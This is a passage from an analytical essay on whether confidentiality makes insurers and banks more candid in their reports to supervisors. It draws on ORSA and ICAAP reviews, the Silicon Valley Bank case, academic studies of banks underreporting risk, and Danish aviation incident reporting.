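Stress tests are a good place to look for candor because an insurer can avoid a damaging admission by choosing a mild one. BaFin returned to the subject in 2020 with spot checks on ORSA reports, again without saying how many. BaFin's *How insurers can get stress tests right* (2020) describes numerous tests that had no material effect on the figures they were meant to strain. Insurers often did not evaluate the results, or offered a stock conclusion such as "no material impact". They often tested one factor at a time, such as share prices, and rarely combined a market shock with a surge in claims. They only occasionally included a reverse stress test.

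BaFin also found good examples, in which some insurers explained what caused each effect and reported separately how the shock changed the capital they had and the capital they needed. Reporting the two separately matters because a loss may not show up in the solvency ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fall in share prices cuts an insurer's capital from €180 million to €135 million. Its shares are now worth less, so its capital requirement also falls, from €100 million to €75 million. The insurer has lost a quarter of its capital, but its ratio is still 180%.

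Gibraltar's supervisor found arbitrary stress tests in the reports that insurers submitted by the end of 2015, just before the full Solvency II rules took effect. The Gibraltar Financial Services Commission's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Feedback Document* (2016) gives the example of insurers that tested a 5% rise in their loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) without explaining why they chose 5%. The regulator wanted scenarios that were extreme but still plausible, comparable in severity to the one-in-200-year loss that underlies the EU capital requirement. It concluded that every firm could improve its stress testing.

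More experienced insurers had trouble with this too. Five years into the regime, Irish supervisors read the reports of the country's more important insurers (Central Bank of Ireland, *Insurance Newsletter*, 2021). Most insurers had a well-established process, but some had submitted reverse stress tests that did not threaten either of the two EU capital requirements, even though such a test is supposed to start from failure. Many also counted on their parent company to rescue them, and the Central Bank wanted them to test whether the parent could.

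In Hong Kong, many insurers designed only one scenario of their own, and a few ran no stress test on key risks they had identified themselves. Any supervisor who compares two chapters of the same report can see that a test is missing, so omitting it would be a poor way to hide a risk. It seems more likely that different people wrote the chapters without reading each other's.

Singapore's supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has complained about insurers' stress tests twice. Taruc (2017), in *Singapore insurers called to “refine” risk assessment reports*, describes a review in which MAS warned that insurers using only its prescribed scenarios might have missed others that suited them better. On 2 January 2026 MAS issued a circular on lapses in ORSA submissions. According to Regulation Asia's *Monetary Authority of Singapore*, MAS had found missing stress tests and misread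 requirements in its reviews of recent reports, and it warned insurers against box-ticking. An automated summary of the circular, *ID 01/26 MAS Notice 126* (2026), adds that MAS reminded insurers not to rely entirely on a report written for their whole corporate group. The supervisor learns little about the local company from a group report, even if the insurer isn't concealing anything. Neither account of the circular gives the number of reports that MAS reviewed. Singapore had required ORSAs since 2014, so inexperience is a weaker excuse there than it was in Gibraltar or Hong Kong.

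### Admissions that could raise the capital requirement

The argument that confidentiality makes insurers more candid is tested most severely when they must judge how far their risks depart from the assumptions behind their capital requirement. EIOPA's *Final Report CP08 ORSA* records that respondents to an early consultation on the European rules worried about how supervisors would react to a significant departure. They expected an honest answer to have bad consequences for them even before they had written any reports.

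Supervisors found the reports weak on departures from the standard formula. EIOPA (2017) drew on national supervisors' assessments made after Solvency II began in 2016. It found that most insurers had made good progress but relied too much on the standard formula in managing their risks, and it urged them to assess departures from it thoroughly. It also wanted more active boards and better stress tests. In Gibraltar, most submissions gave little detail on departures from the formula.

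German insurers sometimes offset risks that the formula underestimates against risks that it overestimates, which could cancel out a departure. For example, an insurer might find that the formula requires €10 million too little for floods and €10 million too much for falling bond prices, and report no significant departure. BaFin permits this only if insurers show that they meet strict conditions.

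BaFin also received few of the extra reports that insurers should send when their risks change materially. An insurer that sends one is telling the supervisor that something may have gone wrong. BaFin reminded insurers that they must report the result even when the suspected change turns out not to be material. The small number might mean that little had changed, that insurers had not noticed changes or that they preferred to wait for the annual report.

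The most uniform answers come from the Isle of Man, a British crown dependency. Its regulator surveyed 93 low-impact insurers, which it supervises mainly through sector-wide reviews, and all of them responded, according to the Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024). The regulator also examined further documents from ten of them. Every insurer that had to check for a material departure from the capital formula's assumptions reported none.

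That unanimity is less striking than it sounds, because the rules exempt one class of insurer from the check, and the regulator's other figures imply that at most about 25 of the 93 were outside that class. Suppose each of 25 insurers had an independent one-in-ten chance of a material departure, and all of them knew the truth and told it. All 25 would then answer no about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵). If the chance of a departure were one in twenty, they would all answer no about 28% of the time. The unanimity is therefore suspicious only if departures are fairly common, and the regulator gives no independent estimate of how common they are. Also, 30% of the insurers outside the exempt class had no actuary contribute to the ORSA, so some may have answered no without the expertise to tell whether there was a departure.

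All 93 insurers also answered that the board had steered the assessment and challenged the results. Supervisors who looked for evidence of such challenge in other jurisdictions often did not find it. Most submissions in Gibraltar did not adequately document the board's involvement. In Singapore, Taruc reports, MAS often could not tell from board minutes whether directors had actively discussed the ORSA with management. The recorded discussions mostly concerned capital, stress test results and compliance, and directors seldom seemed to have asked whether the scenarios were plausible or what new risks were emerging. The insurers' answers on a form are weak evidence that Isle of Man boards were more diligent, though they may well have been.

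The same questionnaire contains a good many admissions:

| What the insurer was asked | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Did the board challenge the results? | 100% |
| Does the report include forward-looking stress tests? | 98% |
| Does it assess whether risk management is adequate? | 72% |
| Does it include a reverse stress test? | 71% |
| Did the insurer consider capital for needs beyond the legal requirement? | 52% |
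| Does the report assess in words the material risks that cannot be quantified? | 49% |

The island's rules list reverse stress tests among the methods an ORSA must include, so 29% of the insurers told their regulator about an apparent shortcoming. They may have thought that admitting it would do them little harm. A missing test probably leads to a reminder, whereas a departure from the formula could mean having to hold more capital, and a passive board reflects badly on the directors who approve the report. The pattern would fit insurers that are frank about small failings and guarded about large ones. It would also fit small, simple insurers that have attentive boards and don't want to run elaborate tests.

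### Signs of candor

Ireland's insurance supervisor, the Central Bank of Ireland, compared some insurers' past forecasts with what happened, which is unusual for a review of this kind. The insurers had tended to overestimate the capital they would need and underestimate the capital they would have, so their solvency turned out better than they had forecast. The bank suggests that they sold less insurance than they expected and earned more on it. An insurer trying to disguise a weak position would probably have forecast better solvency than it achieved.

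This is among the best evidence in insurers' favor because it is based on outcomes rather than wording. However, the forecasts were for normal conditions, and an insurer can be cautious about an ordinary year while omitting the event that would ruin the company. A low forecast is also comfortable for an insurer because it makes the next year's result look better. And few insurers had themselves compared their forecasts with the results.

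Some Hong Kong insurers documented breaches of their own risk limits and what they had done about them. A few admitted to the supervisor that they had not yet used the ORSA in business decisions, which is a central purpose of the exercise. In Ireland, some insurers attached a record of the board's discussions, decisions and challenges, which the Central Bank found useful in judging how much the insurer relied on its ORSA.

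Insurers' assessments of climate risk have improved most clearly. In April 2021 EIOPA asked insurers to assess whether climate change posed a material risk to them. If it did, they were to analyze at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2°C and one well above it. EIOPA published practical guidance in 2022 and checked the results in 2024, using a sample that covered about 85% of the European market but only 26% of insurers. According to EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025), most of the insurers now included climate scenarios in their ORSAs, unlike in 2021. Their analysis was deeper, many quantified the risk, and a growing number linked it to specific actions.

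Confidentiality can't explain the change, because the ORSA was as confidential in 2021 as in 2024. A clear request, guidance on how to meet it and the prospect of being checked are more likely causes, though growing public concern about the climate may have contributed. Climate change is also a fairly easy risk to admit, because an insurer shares it with all its competitors and did not cause it.

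Even so, EIOPA found that insurers in countries with similar exposure reached different conclusions about whether the risk was material, and differences in their risks did not seem to fully explain this. It suspected that they applied different thresholds, methods or levels of ambition. Poor data probably contributed too. Insurers struggled to find reliable figures on their exposure, and some resorted to simplified methods or qualitative assumptions.

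### What insurers tell the public

If confidentiality made insurers franker, their public reports should be worse than their ORSAs. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, reviewed the public solvency reports of 61 Irish insurers of all sizes. Deloitte's *Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR)* calls the section on governance very "boilerplate", with no real insight into the particular company. Important insurers generally explained their risks clearly, but some of the least important ones listed generic risks. Supervisors make very similar complaints about ORSAs.

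The two kinds of report differ more on stress tests. The rules for the public report also call for details of stress tests on material risks, but insurers of every size struggled to provide them. Most gave the effects of the standard formula's own shocks, but few gave figures from stress tests or reverse stress tests. The Central Bank of Ireland, however, describes reverse stress tests as a typical part of the country's ORSAs, so Irish insurers seem to have given their supervisor numbers about bad scenarios that they rarely gave the public.

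This supports the candor argument but doesn't prove it, because insurers had another reason to leave the figures out of the public report. An ORSA exists largely to examine such scenarios, whereas the public report is supposed to be understandable to an average policyholder. Some of the reverse stress tests that insurers gave the supervisor were also too mild to threaten the company, so sharing them in confidence revealed little.

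Public reports can contain damaging admissions too. KPMG's *Insurers' 2025 annual financial statements* (2026) examines the annual reports of 55 insurers around the world. Many of the insurers explained their methods and main judgments in terms specific to the company, while some still used boilerplate. Two corrected past errors, one of which involved using mortality rates from earlier periods for certain contracts. These disclosures show that public reports can go beyond stock phrases, but they don't show what insurers would volunteer, because they concern accounting more than risk and accounting standards prescribe much of their content.

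### Concealment, ignorance or low effort

No one has published a matched set of public and confidential ORSAs from similar insurers, so the reviews cannot isolate the effect of confidentiality. Confidential reports may be full of stock phrases and still be franker than public ones would have been. The reviews can rule out only the stronger claim that confidentiality alone makes a report frank.

Supervisors' reviews probably also make ORSAs look worse than they are. Supervisors publish them to get better reports the next year, and criticism helps with that more than praise does. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority states that it reports only exceptions, though it adds that insurers should not assume it approves of what it doesn't mention. Most of the other reviews use words like "many" and "some" instead of counts. Several cover insurers' first attempts, and IAIS finds that reports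 improve with practice and feedback. It also warns that supervisors' own staff may not fully understand the ORSA and may review it inconsistently.

Some reports may lack detail because insurers misunderstand how much to write. American insurers file a "summary report", and one comment in NAIC working papers suggests that this label confuses filers and that regulators often have to ask them for more detail. Another comment objects that regulators seem to ask for more than the board receives. An insurer could be entirely open with its directors and still send a summary that its supervisor finds too thin.

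Lack of skill is another likely cause, especially at small companies. *ORSA Schweiz* (2018), a Swiss study, surveyed 36 insurers anonymously and interviewed nine industry experts. The smallest insurers considered technical expertise their greatest difficulty, while the larger ones ranked it last. Insurers selling directly to customers, including health insurers, struggled most with inventing a scenario that would threaten the company's existence. Many respondents found such scenarios abstract and unrealistic, and insurers often built them by combining milder ones or raising the numbers until the company was in danger of insolvency. These difficulties may explain many of the missing and weak reverse stress tests, even if the insurers had no wish to conceal anything. Two-thirds of the respondents thought the ORSA added real value, and a minority regarded it as essentially a compliance exercise.

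Deloitte's findings are consistent with this. Among the Irish insurers in its sample, the more important ones explained their risks better in their solvency reports. All of them wrote for the same public, so readership can't explain the gap, though differences in staff and experience could.

Fear of the supervisor may also be a cause. IAIS writes that insurers will share forward-looking information openly only if they trust the supervisor and have no "fear of punitive regulatory actions". It lists this as a challenge of running an ORSA regime, even though the reports are normally confidential.

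Most reviewers worked mainly from the reports themselves, which makes it hard to separate these causes. The Gibraltar Financial Services Commission also had risk registers, the internal lists of risks that some insurers had submitted. It found that key risks in the reports, and risks that insurers had stress-tested, were missing from the registers. The Commission took this as evidence that processes were poor and that insurers were not using the ORSA in their business. If insurers were concealing serious risks, those risks would more likely appear in the register but not in the report.

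## How frank are the confidential assessments that banks write?

Outsiders can check banks' assessments more closely than insurers'. Supervisors have asked banks to grade themselves, then compared those grades with the supervisors' own views. Economists have compared banks' risk figures with later losses and with other banks' figures for the same loans.

### Twenty firms grade themselves

In November 2008, supervisors from seven countries asked 20 of the world's largest financial firms to assess their own risk management (Senior Supervisors Group, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008*, 2009). The firms had to measure themselves against a template of 188 recommendations and observations, arranged under 32 topics. The supervisors drew these from five studies that industry bodies and public authorities had published that year.

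The Senior Supervisors Group's *Self-Assessment Template* (2009) contains both broad items, such as a recommendation for clear policies that make senior management, especially the chief executive, responsible for managing risk, and specific ones, such as a recommendation that the chief risk officer commission a periodic review of the firm's spending on risk management. For each item, a firm gave itself a 3 if its practice fully matched the recommendation, a 2 if partially and a 1 if not at all. Its grade for a topic was the average of these scores. The firms presented the results to their boards and supervisors in early 2009, and supervisors then interviewed 15 of them. The group published only totals, so outsiders did not learn how any one firm had graded itself.

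Twenty firms rated themselves on 32 topics, for a possible 640 grades. They rated themselves fully aligned 404 times, partially aligned 189 times and not aligned three times, and left the other 44 entries blank or marked them "not applicable". About two-thirds of the grades given were the highest available, at a time when most major financial institutions had needed some form of assistance. The supervisors concluded that the assessments were "in aggregate, too positive".

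| Topic | Firms that rated themselves fully aligned (of 20) | What supervisors found across the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Governance roles and responsibilities | 20 | Unclear whether recent changes had improved governance |
| Incentives and pay | 14 | Doubts that proposed reforms would last |
| Risk appetite | 13 | Too little evidence that boards set it or monitored it |
| Scope of stress scenarios | 7 | Most firms lacked regular, robust firm-wide stress tests |
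| Concentrations of risk | 7 | A weakness, which the firms also recognized |

Bad grades are scarce partly because each grade is an average. A firm that fully met half the recommendations under a topic and ignored the other half would average 2, or "partially aligned". It could therefore answer every item honestly and still get a grade that hid a serious gap.

The firms graded themselves most generously on governance. All 20 claimed full alignment on policies, roles and internal communication. Yet they gave little information to support their claims that directors had the technical expertise to understand risk, and only a few offered clear evidence that this expertise had improved. Managers may have found it awkward to give governance a low grade in a document they had to present to the board. The supervisors' kinder explanation is that firms can redraw reporting lines and rewrite committee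 charters quickly and cheaply, whereas new computer systems take years.

The firms also made some damaging admissions. Several acknowledged taking different risks from those their boards thought they were taking. Two-thirds said they could only partially meet the recommendation to estimate certain exposures within hours. One firm had counted more than 150 pay plans and found that some rewarded the wrong behavior. Only two firms said they ran reverse stress tests.

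The supervisors largely agreed with the firms about which areas were weakest, but thought those weaknesses were more serious and harder to fix. The firms seem to have known where their problems were but underestimated, or understated, how bad they were. The two sides disagreed partly because some firms gave themselves full credit for improvements they had only planned or partly completed. A manager who has just approved the budget for a new system may sincerely regard the problem as solved.

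The exercise cannot measure how far the firms exaggerated, because the supervisors did not validate the submissions or publish their own grades for comparison. The supervisors may also have been unusually strict, because a crisis had just shown how much they had missed. But their criticism isn't based only on hindsight, since counting a planned improvement as finished is a mistake whatever happens afterward.

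### Risk data

Poor data was one of the weaknesses that firms admitted in 2009. During the crisis, many could not work out within hours how much a trading partner owed them across all their businesses. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published principles for collecting and reporting such data. Its *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports how supervisors rated 31 of the world's most important banks on each principle, from 1 to 4. Seven years after the expected date, only two banks fully complied with all the principles, and no principle had been fully adopted by every bank.

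The banks tended to view their progress more positively than their supervisors did. Some considered themselves fully compliant, in a few cases for several review cycles, while still running multi-year programs to repair systemic faults in their data. Most of these banks had interpreted the principles narrowly, as not covering all their data problems. The Committee does not say how many banks overrated themselves or by how much.

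A bank can mislead without writing anything false by interpreting the principles narrowly. Suppose it decides that they apply only to its ten main risk reports. Its staff correct those reports by hand every month, and it declares itself compliant, although the underlying records still contradict each other. A supervisor who thinks the principles also cover the records will disagree. But the bank is probably not trying to hide the problem, because it is openly spending years and a lot of money on fixing it.

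Fear of the supervisor doesn't explain these self-ratings well either. Supervisors mostly responded to poor data with follow-up letters and demands for independent reviews, and very rarely used harsher measures, such as a higher capital requirement or a limit on dividends. Banks therefore had little to fear from admitting to poor data, though they also had little to fear from overrating themselves if the supervisor disagreed. The Basel Committee now recommends that supervisors consider harsher measures against banks with long-standing faults. That might speed up repairs, but it would also give banks a stronger reason to call their data adequate.

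### What euro area banks write about their capital

The most detailed evidence on the ICAAP comes from ECB (2020). The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, examined the ICAAP documents that 37 of them submitted in April 2019. ECB staff and national supervisors completed a standard questionnaire about each bank, and the teams that supervised the banks checked the main results. The reviewers assumed that the documents described the banks' practices accurately, so they examined what banks chose to write about more than whether it was true.

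Each bank must produce a capital adequacy statement, in which the board assesses whether the bank has enough capital. The statements averaged 22 pages. Every board member had signed at only one in three banks, and nobody had signed at one in four. Of the 37 banks, 28 explained the major changes in their ICAAP, and 28 explained the main conclusions of their stress tests. Only 14 explained the main weaknesses of their ICAAP. Another 11 mentioned weaknesses without explaining them, and the remaining 12 mentioned none.

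The reviewers' "mentioned" category included banks that had copied wording from the ECB's own guide. This is pure boilerplate, since the supervisor already knows what its guide says. Copying protects a bank from accusations of omitting a required subject and takes much less work than explaining what the bank does. Neither motive depends much on whether the public will read the document.

Some banks did better. The reviewers praised the practice of describing the main weaknesses of the ICAAP, analyzing how they might affect the board's conclusion about capital, and setting out when and how the bank would fix them. Supervisors can use such a description to decide where to look and to hold the bank to a deadline.

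The banks' stress tests are easier to compare because they produce a number. A bank's CET1 ratio is its highest-quality capital, mainly shareholders' equity, as a share of its risk-weighted assets. In the worst scenario each bank devised for itself, this ratio fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points. In the 2018 stress test run by the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, it fell by an average of 4.8 points for the same banks. Both averages exclude one extreme outlier. Only about one bank in ten tested itself more harshly than the EBA did.

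A bank's own scenario should arguably be harsher than the EBA's, because the EBA applied the same severe recession to every bank, whereas each bank could aim its own test at its particular weak points. The ECB suggests that many banks failed to do so, chose scenarios that were too mild, or estimated the effects on their capital unrealistically. In one extreme case, a bank's capital ratio was higher under stress than before it.

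The confidentiality of the ICAAPs did not lead banks to choose a scenario comparable in severity to the EBA's. But this comparison doesn't show that publication makes banks franker, because the EBA, not the banks, chose the scenario for the public results.

Other choices made banks look stronger. When calculating possible losses on traded assets, many assumed they would hold the assets for only ten days, which amounts to assuming they would sell soon after trouble began and stay out of the market for the rest of the year. More than half the banks had no well-developed method for deciding what counted as capital, and banks often included items without justification or failed to subtract hidden losses. Almost half did not systematically look for dangers that cut across different types of risk, yet some of these still lowered their estimates of total risk on the grounds that different risks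 would not occur together.

Mistakes that all make banks seem safer look suspicious, but supervisors search harder for understated risk than for overstated risk, so they are likely to find more of it. The review also found that the banks' own estimates of risk were materially higher than the standard minimum requirements, although the ECB had doubts about the methods behind them. A bank that cared only about looking safe had no reason to report so much risk.

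About a third of the banks also reported that at least one of their adverse scenarios would push them below the safety margin their own managers had set. Few of them used the results to plan a response. If these banks had wanted to hide bad results, they could have chosen a milder scenario. It seems more likely that they ran the test because the supervisor required it and then filed the results.

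Carelessness explains part of the record. The ECB also requires banks to submit ICAAP figures on standard forms. In 2019, 64% of the forms initially arrived without obvious errors, 30% had errors, and 6% were not available in time. Staff at the banks had left cells blank, entered implausible figures or reported capital that did not agree with the bank's other filings. Leaving a cell blank would be a poor way to deceive the supervisor, who would easily notice it and ask for the figure.

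### How Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumptions

A bank can also make its risk model more lenient and then accurately report the model's results. Silicon Valley Bank did this at least twice in the year before it collapsed, as the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains. (SVBFG was the bank's parent company.) The bank had taken in large deposits, mostly uninsured, from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

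The bank measured this danger partly by its economic value of equity, which is the value today of all its future receipts minus the value today of all its future payments. It calculated how much this value would fall if interest rates rose and set limits on the fall. The calculation depends heavily on how long depositors leave their money in the bank. A low-interest deposit that stays for years becomes more valuable to the bank when rates rise, which offsets some of the loss on the bonds.

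The following invented figures show how much the assumption matters. A bank has assets worth $100 billion and deposits worth $90 billion, which leaves equity of $10 billion. For each percentage point that interest rates rise, the assets lose 6% of their value. If the bank assumes that its depositors will leave fairly soon, the value of what it owes them falls by only 2% per point. If it assumes that they will stay much longer, that value falls by 5%. Now suppose that rates rise by two points:

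| | Depositors leave soon | Depositors stay longer |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of assets | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Fall in the value of deposits owed | $3.6 billion | $9 billion |
| Loss of equity | $8.4 billion | $3 billion |
| Equity that remains | $1.6 billion | $7 billion |

The bank owns the same bonds and owes the same deposits in both columns.

Silicon Valley Bank had exceeded its limits for long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. In April 2022 the bank began to assume, based on a consultant's study and its own analysis, that its deposits would stay longer. This lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. The Federal Reserve found the change poorly supported because many of the deposits were recent, the bank had little historical data, its customers were unusual, and depositors tend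 to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly.

The bank did something similar with its liquidity stress test, which estimated whether it could raise enough cash if depositors withdrew their money. At the end of August 2022, the test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. In October, the bank changed two of the test's assumptions. Changing the assumption about loans it had promised but not yet paid out cut the cash it needed in the test by about $8 billion, and changing the one about its cash needs during the day cut it by about $5 billion. The bank also took steps to improve its actual liquidity, such as borrowing more from the Federal Home Loan Banks and working to expand its other sources of funding, but it had not completed them when it failed.

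It is uncertain whether the bank meant to mislead anyone. The Federal Reserve writes that management's intent behind the October changes "is not clear" from the bank's records or from interviews with supervisors. The timing is suspicious, since the bank softened its assumptions just when the results were bad. Managers' pay also gave them a reason to prefer profit to caution, because it depended on short-term earnings and shareholders' returns and did not take risk into account. But people with such incentives may convince themselves that loyal customers will stay.

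The supervisors had access to much of the bad news. The bank's reports showed that its liquidity was getting worse, and supervisors knew about the October changes and planned to review them in 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that an internal report from late 2021 had already noted the breach of the interest rate limits. Yet supervisors kept rating the bank's liquidity as satisfactory. Both they and the bank called the 30-day shortfall "operational", meaning that the bank had assets it could not yet turn into cash quickly enough.

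The bank's directors had less information than a board needs, and on some points the bank was more open with its supervisor than with them. The risk committee heard about the breaches of the interest rate limits, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew of them. Managers did not properly alert the board to the liquidity problem until November 2022.

In their unfinished 2023 review, supervisors worried most about an older assumption in the bank's test, that a large part of the withdrawals would not come until the second and third months of a crisis. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day.

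### Trading losses as a check on candor

Each of these reviews relies to some extent on a supervisor's opinion. Trading losses provide a more objective test. A bank that trades in bonds, shares or currencies reports its value-at-risk, which is a loss it should exceed only rarely. For example, it might say it expects to lose more than €10 million on only one trading day in 100. Each day it loses more is called an exception. If exceptions happen much more often than the bank predicted, it has understated its risk.

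Banks have an incentive to do this because the figure helps determine how much capital they must hold. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng summarize the rule as:

capital charge = *k* × value-at-risk

The bank estimates its own value-at-risk and makes many choices in doing so, such as how much past data to use and how closely to assume that different markets move together. The multiplier *k* depends on the number of exceptions in the past year. A bank that reports a low figure needs less capital immediately but may need more later if exceptions raise *k*. Sizova describes this as a trade-off between lower capital requirements now and penalties later if someone detects the misreporting.

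Suppose, with invented figures, that *k* is 3 for a bank with a good record and rises to at most 4 for a bank with a bad one. A bank whose true value-at-risk is €100 million needs €300 million of capital if it reports honestly. If it reports €60 million, it needs only €180 million at first. Once the exceptions accumulate, *k* may rise to 4 and the requirement to €240 million, still €60 million less than if it had reported honestly. With these multipliers, any understatement of more than a quarter saves capital even after the maximum increase. To deter such understatement, the supervisor would need another response, such as rejecting the bank's model.

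Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks respond to this incentive. They reasoned that a bank with little equity gains most from reporting a low figure, because it can least afford to hold more capital. They compared each bank's equity in one quarter with its exceptions in the next, and found that exceptions became substantially more frequent after equity fell. In the paper's first draft (2014), they found that a fall in equity of one standard deviation, a measure of how much equity typically varies, led to three times as many exceptions.

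A tripling of the exception rate would be hard to see at any one bank. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an honest bank that expects an exception on one day in 100 will average 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and a bank with three times that rate will average 1.89. If the days are independent, the honest bank will still have two or more exceptions in about 13% of quarters, and the riskier bank will have none in about 15%. A supervisor who looks at only one quarter could easily suspect the wrong bank. Economists can detect the pattern because they study many banks over many quarters.

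Sudden market turbulence could explain some of the pattern, even if every bank reported honestly. In turbulent markets, banks lose money, and models built on calmer months understate the risk. Exceptions would then become more frequent at banks with falling equity. The underreporting was especially common when risk was high across the financial system, which this explanation would also predict.

Begley and his coauthors therefore ran another test, using a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly. Turbulent markets wouldn't make banks on one side of that point behave differently from otherwise similar banks on the other side. The results supported the view that banks underreported to save capital.

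### Different figures for the same borrower

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, avoided the problem of turbulent markets in another way, by comparing different banks' risk estimates for the same loan. Several banks often lend jointly to a large company, as a syndicate, and each reports its own estimate to its regulator. Because the banks are judging the same borrower, differences between their estimates must come from the banks.

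Within these syndicates, banks with less capital reported lower risk, although a bank's capital is not evidence of whether a borrower will repay. In an invented example, a well-capitalized bank reports a 2% chance that a retailer will default within a year, while a weaker bank lending to the same retailer reports 1.2%. The result also held when Plosser and Santos allowed for permanent differences between banks, such as a generally optimistic credit department, so a given bank tended to report lower risk when its own capital was lower.

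The effect was greater for large, risky and opaque loans, where a bank that was deliberately understating risk would be expected to do so most. A large or risky loan requires more capital, so the bank saves more by understating its risk. An opaque loan gives the bank more room for judgment and makes it harder for a supervisor to prove the estimate wrong.

Lenders normally charge risky borrowers more, so good estimates of risk should partly explain loan prices. The estimates of banks with little capital explained prices less well than those of better-capitalized banks. The weaker banks may have known the risk and reported something else, or they may have been worse at estimating it, perhaps because they had cut spending on analysis. But poor analysis alone would produce errors in both directions, and these banks' estimates were lower than those of the other lenders.

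### Shading, optimism and poor data

The syndicate study is the best evidence that banks understate risks deliberately, because it compares estimates of the same risk. The trading study is nearly as strong. In both, banks understate risk more when an honest figure would cost them more, which is hard to explain as an accident. Neither study can identify anyone who knew the right number and reported a lower one. A bank can produce the same result without an explicit lie if its managers question only the models that require more capital.

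Optimism better explains the self-assessments of 2009 and the claims about risk data. Those firms took credit for plans or interpreted a standard generously, but they told supervisors about many of their problems. Poor data explains the blank cells and contradictory figures in the ICAAP forms. The mild stress tests could come from any of the three causes. Silicon Valley Bank is also hard to classify, because its customers' behavior was uncertain and its changes of assumption were convenient for the bank.

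These causes can also reinforce each other. A bank with bad data can defend a wider range of figures, and an optimistic manager will choose from the favorable end. If the supervisor objects, the bank can blame the data.

The two statistical studies bear most directly on the claim that confidentiality makes firms candid. In the syndicate study, the estimates went to regulators, yet weak banks still reported less risk than strong ones. A bank with little capital has more to lose from an honest figure, because the supervisor's response may force it to cut its lending or sell new shares at a bad price. As in the earlier reinsurance example, confidentiality does not reduce that loss.

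The studies don't show how these banks would have reported to the public. In the trading study, Begley and colleagues thought that banks underreported partly to look safe to others in the market, so publicity may also have contributed. If so, making the figures confidential might reduce underreporting, but banks would still have an incentive to underreport to save capital.

The findings also concern numbers used directly to calculate a capital requirement. A paragraph about weak management in an ICAAP has a less certain effect, because a supervisor must first read it and decide what to do. Banks may therefore be less tempted to soften such a paragraph. But softening is also much harder to detect there, because a description of management can't be checked against trading losses.

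## Has changing who reads a report changed what it says?

The reviews of insurers and banks show how candid confidential reports are, but not how candid the same firms would have been in public. Comparing documents written before and after a change in readership can help show the effect of confidentiality. Governments have changed who could read Danish pilots' incident reports, the US central bank's debates, companies' accounts of their doubtful tax claims, and regulators' orders to banks. However, other things usually changed at the same time, and only the tax case concerns documents that companies write about themselves.

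### Incident reports in Denmark

In the 1990s, Danish pilots could voluntarily report incidents that might have affected a flight's safety but had not caused an accident. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), pilots who did so had no protection from prosecution, and nothing kept their reports from the press.

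In 1997, the Danish aviation authority had to reveal the contents of the reports under the freedom of information act. According to Christensen (2007), who was a director at the authority, in *Learning from Incidents*, aircraft operators complained, the accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information, and the number of reports in 1998 was half that of 1996.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to changing only who reads the reports, and it supports the candor argument. But the evidence is two years' totals from one country, with no comparison group. Publication may also have made punishment more likely, because a prosecutor who would never think to ask for a file may read about a near miss in the newspaper.

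The Danish parliament responded in 2001 with a law that made three changes at once. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and airports now had to report incidents or face a fine. The reports became confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests, and disclosing one became an offense. People who reported gained immunity from prosecution and workplace discipline. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), this immunity applies only if the person reports within 72 hours, and it does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

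Reporting then rose sharply. Denmark's paper covers the first two years, and *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (Global Aviation Information Network, 2004) gives separate figures for controllers at Naviair, the country's air traffic control company.

| Reports counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All reports, around the 1997 disclosure | 1996 level | Half that level in 1998 |
| Pilots' reports, around the 2001 law | Level under the voluntary system | More than 75% higher |
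| Controllers' reports, around the 2001 law | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year |
| Controllers' reports of aircraft that came too close together | 15 in the previous year | 40 to 50 in the first year |

Most of the increase from 15 to 980 reports came from matters that controllers now had to report, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure. All 15 of the earlier reports apparently concerned aircraft that came too close together, but at most 50 of the 980 did. The tripling in reports of these close calls is better evidence of candor than the overall increase, because the controller may have been at fault in them.

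Pilots may only have gone back to reporting about as often as they did before publication. If their reports halved after 1997, as reports did overall, and stayed at that level until the law, a 75% increase would have brought them to 88% of the 1996 level (0.5 × 1.75). The new law would then have done little more than reverse the drop caused by publication, even though it also made reporting compulsory and granted immunity. But neither Danish source gives the figures for the years in between.

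The increase lasted. By late March 2007 the authority had received 20,722 reports under the new law, an average of 308 a month, and the fewest came in December 2001. Naviair had also made reporting easier and more rewarding by setting up a department of six investigators and recording specialists, letting controllers file electronically, and telling them what it had concluded from their reports. Some of the increase probably came from these changes rather than from the law.

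### Confidentiality without immunity

Danish controllers have both confidentiality, which limits who may read a report, and immunity, which limits what a reader may do to the person who wrote it. An insurer that files an ORSA has only confidentiality, because its supervisor can act on its contents.

The earlier reinsurance example, in which publicity costs the insurer 10 and the supervisor's action costs it 4, can show how the two differ. Suppose the supervisor could promise to help without taking any action against the insurer. The table gives the chance of discovery above which the insurer would admit the flaw:

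| | Supervisor may act on the admission | Supervisor may only help |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Confidential report | 0.15 | Admits it whatever the chance |

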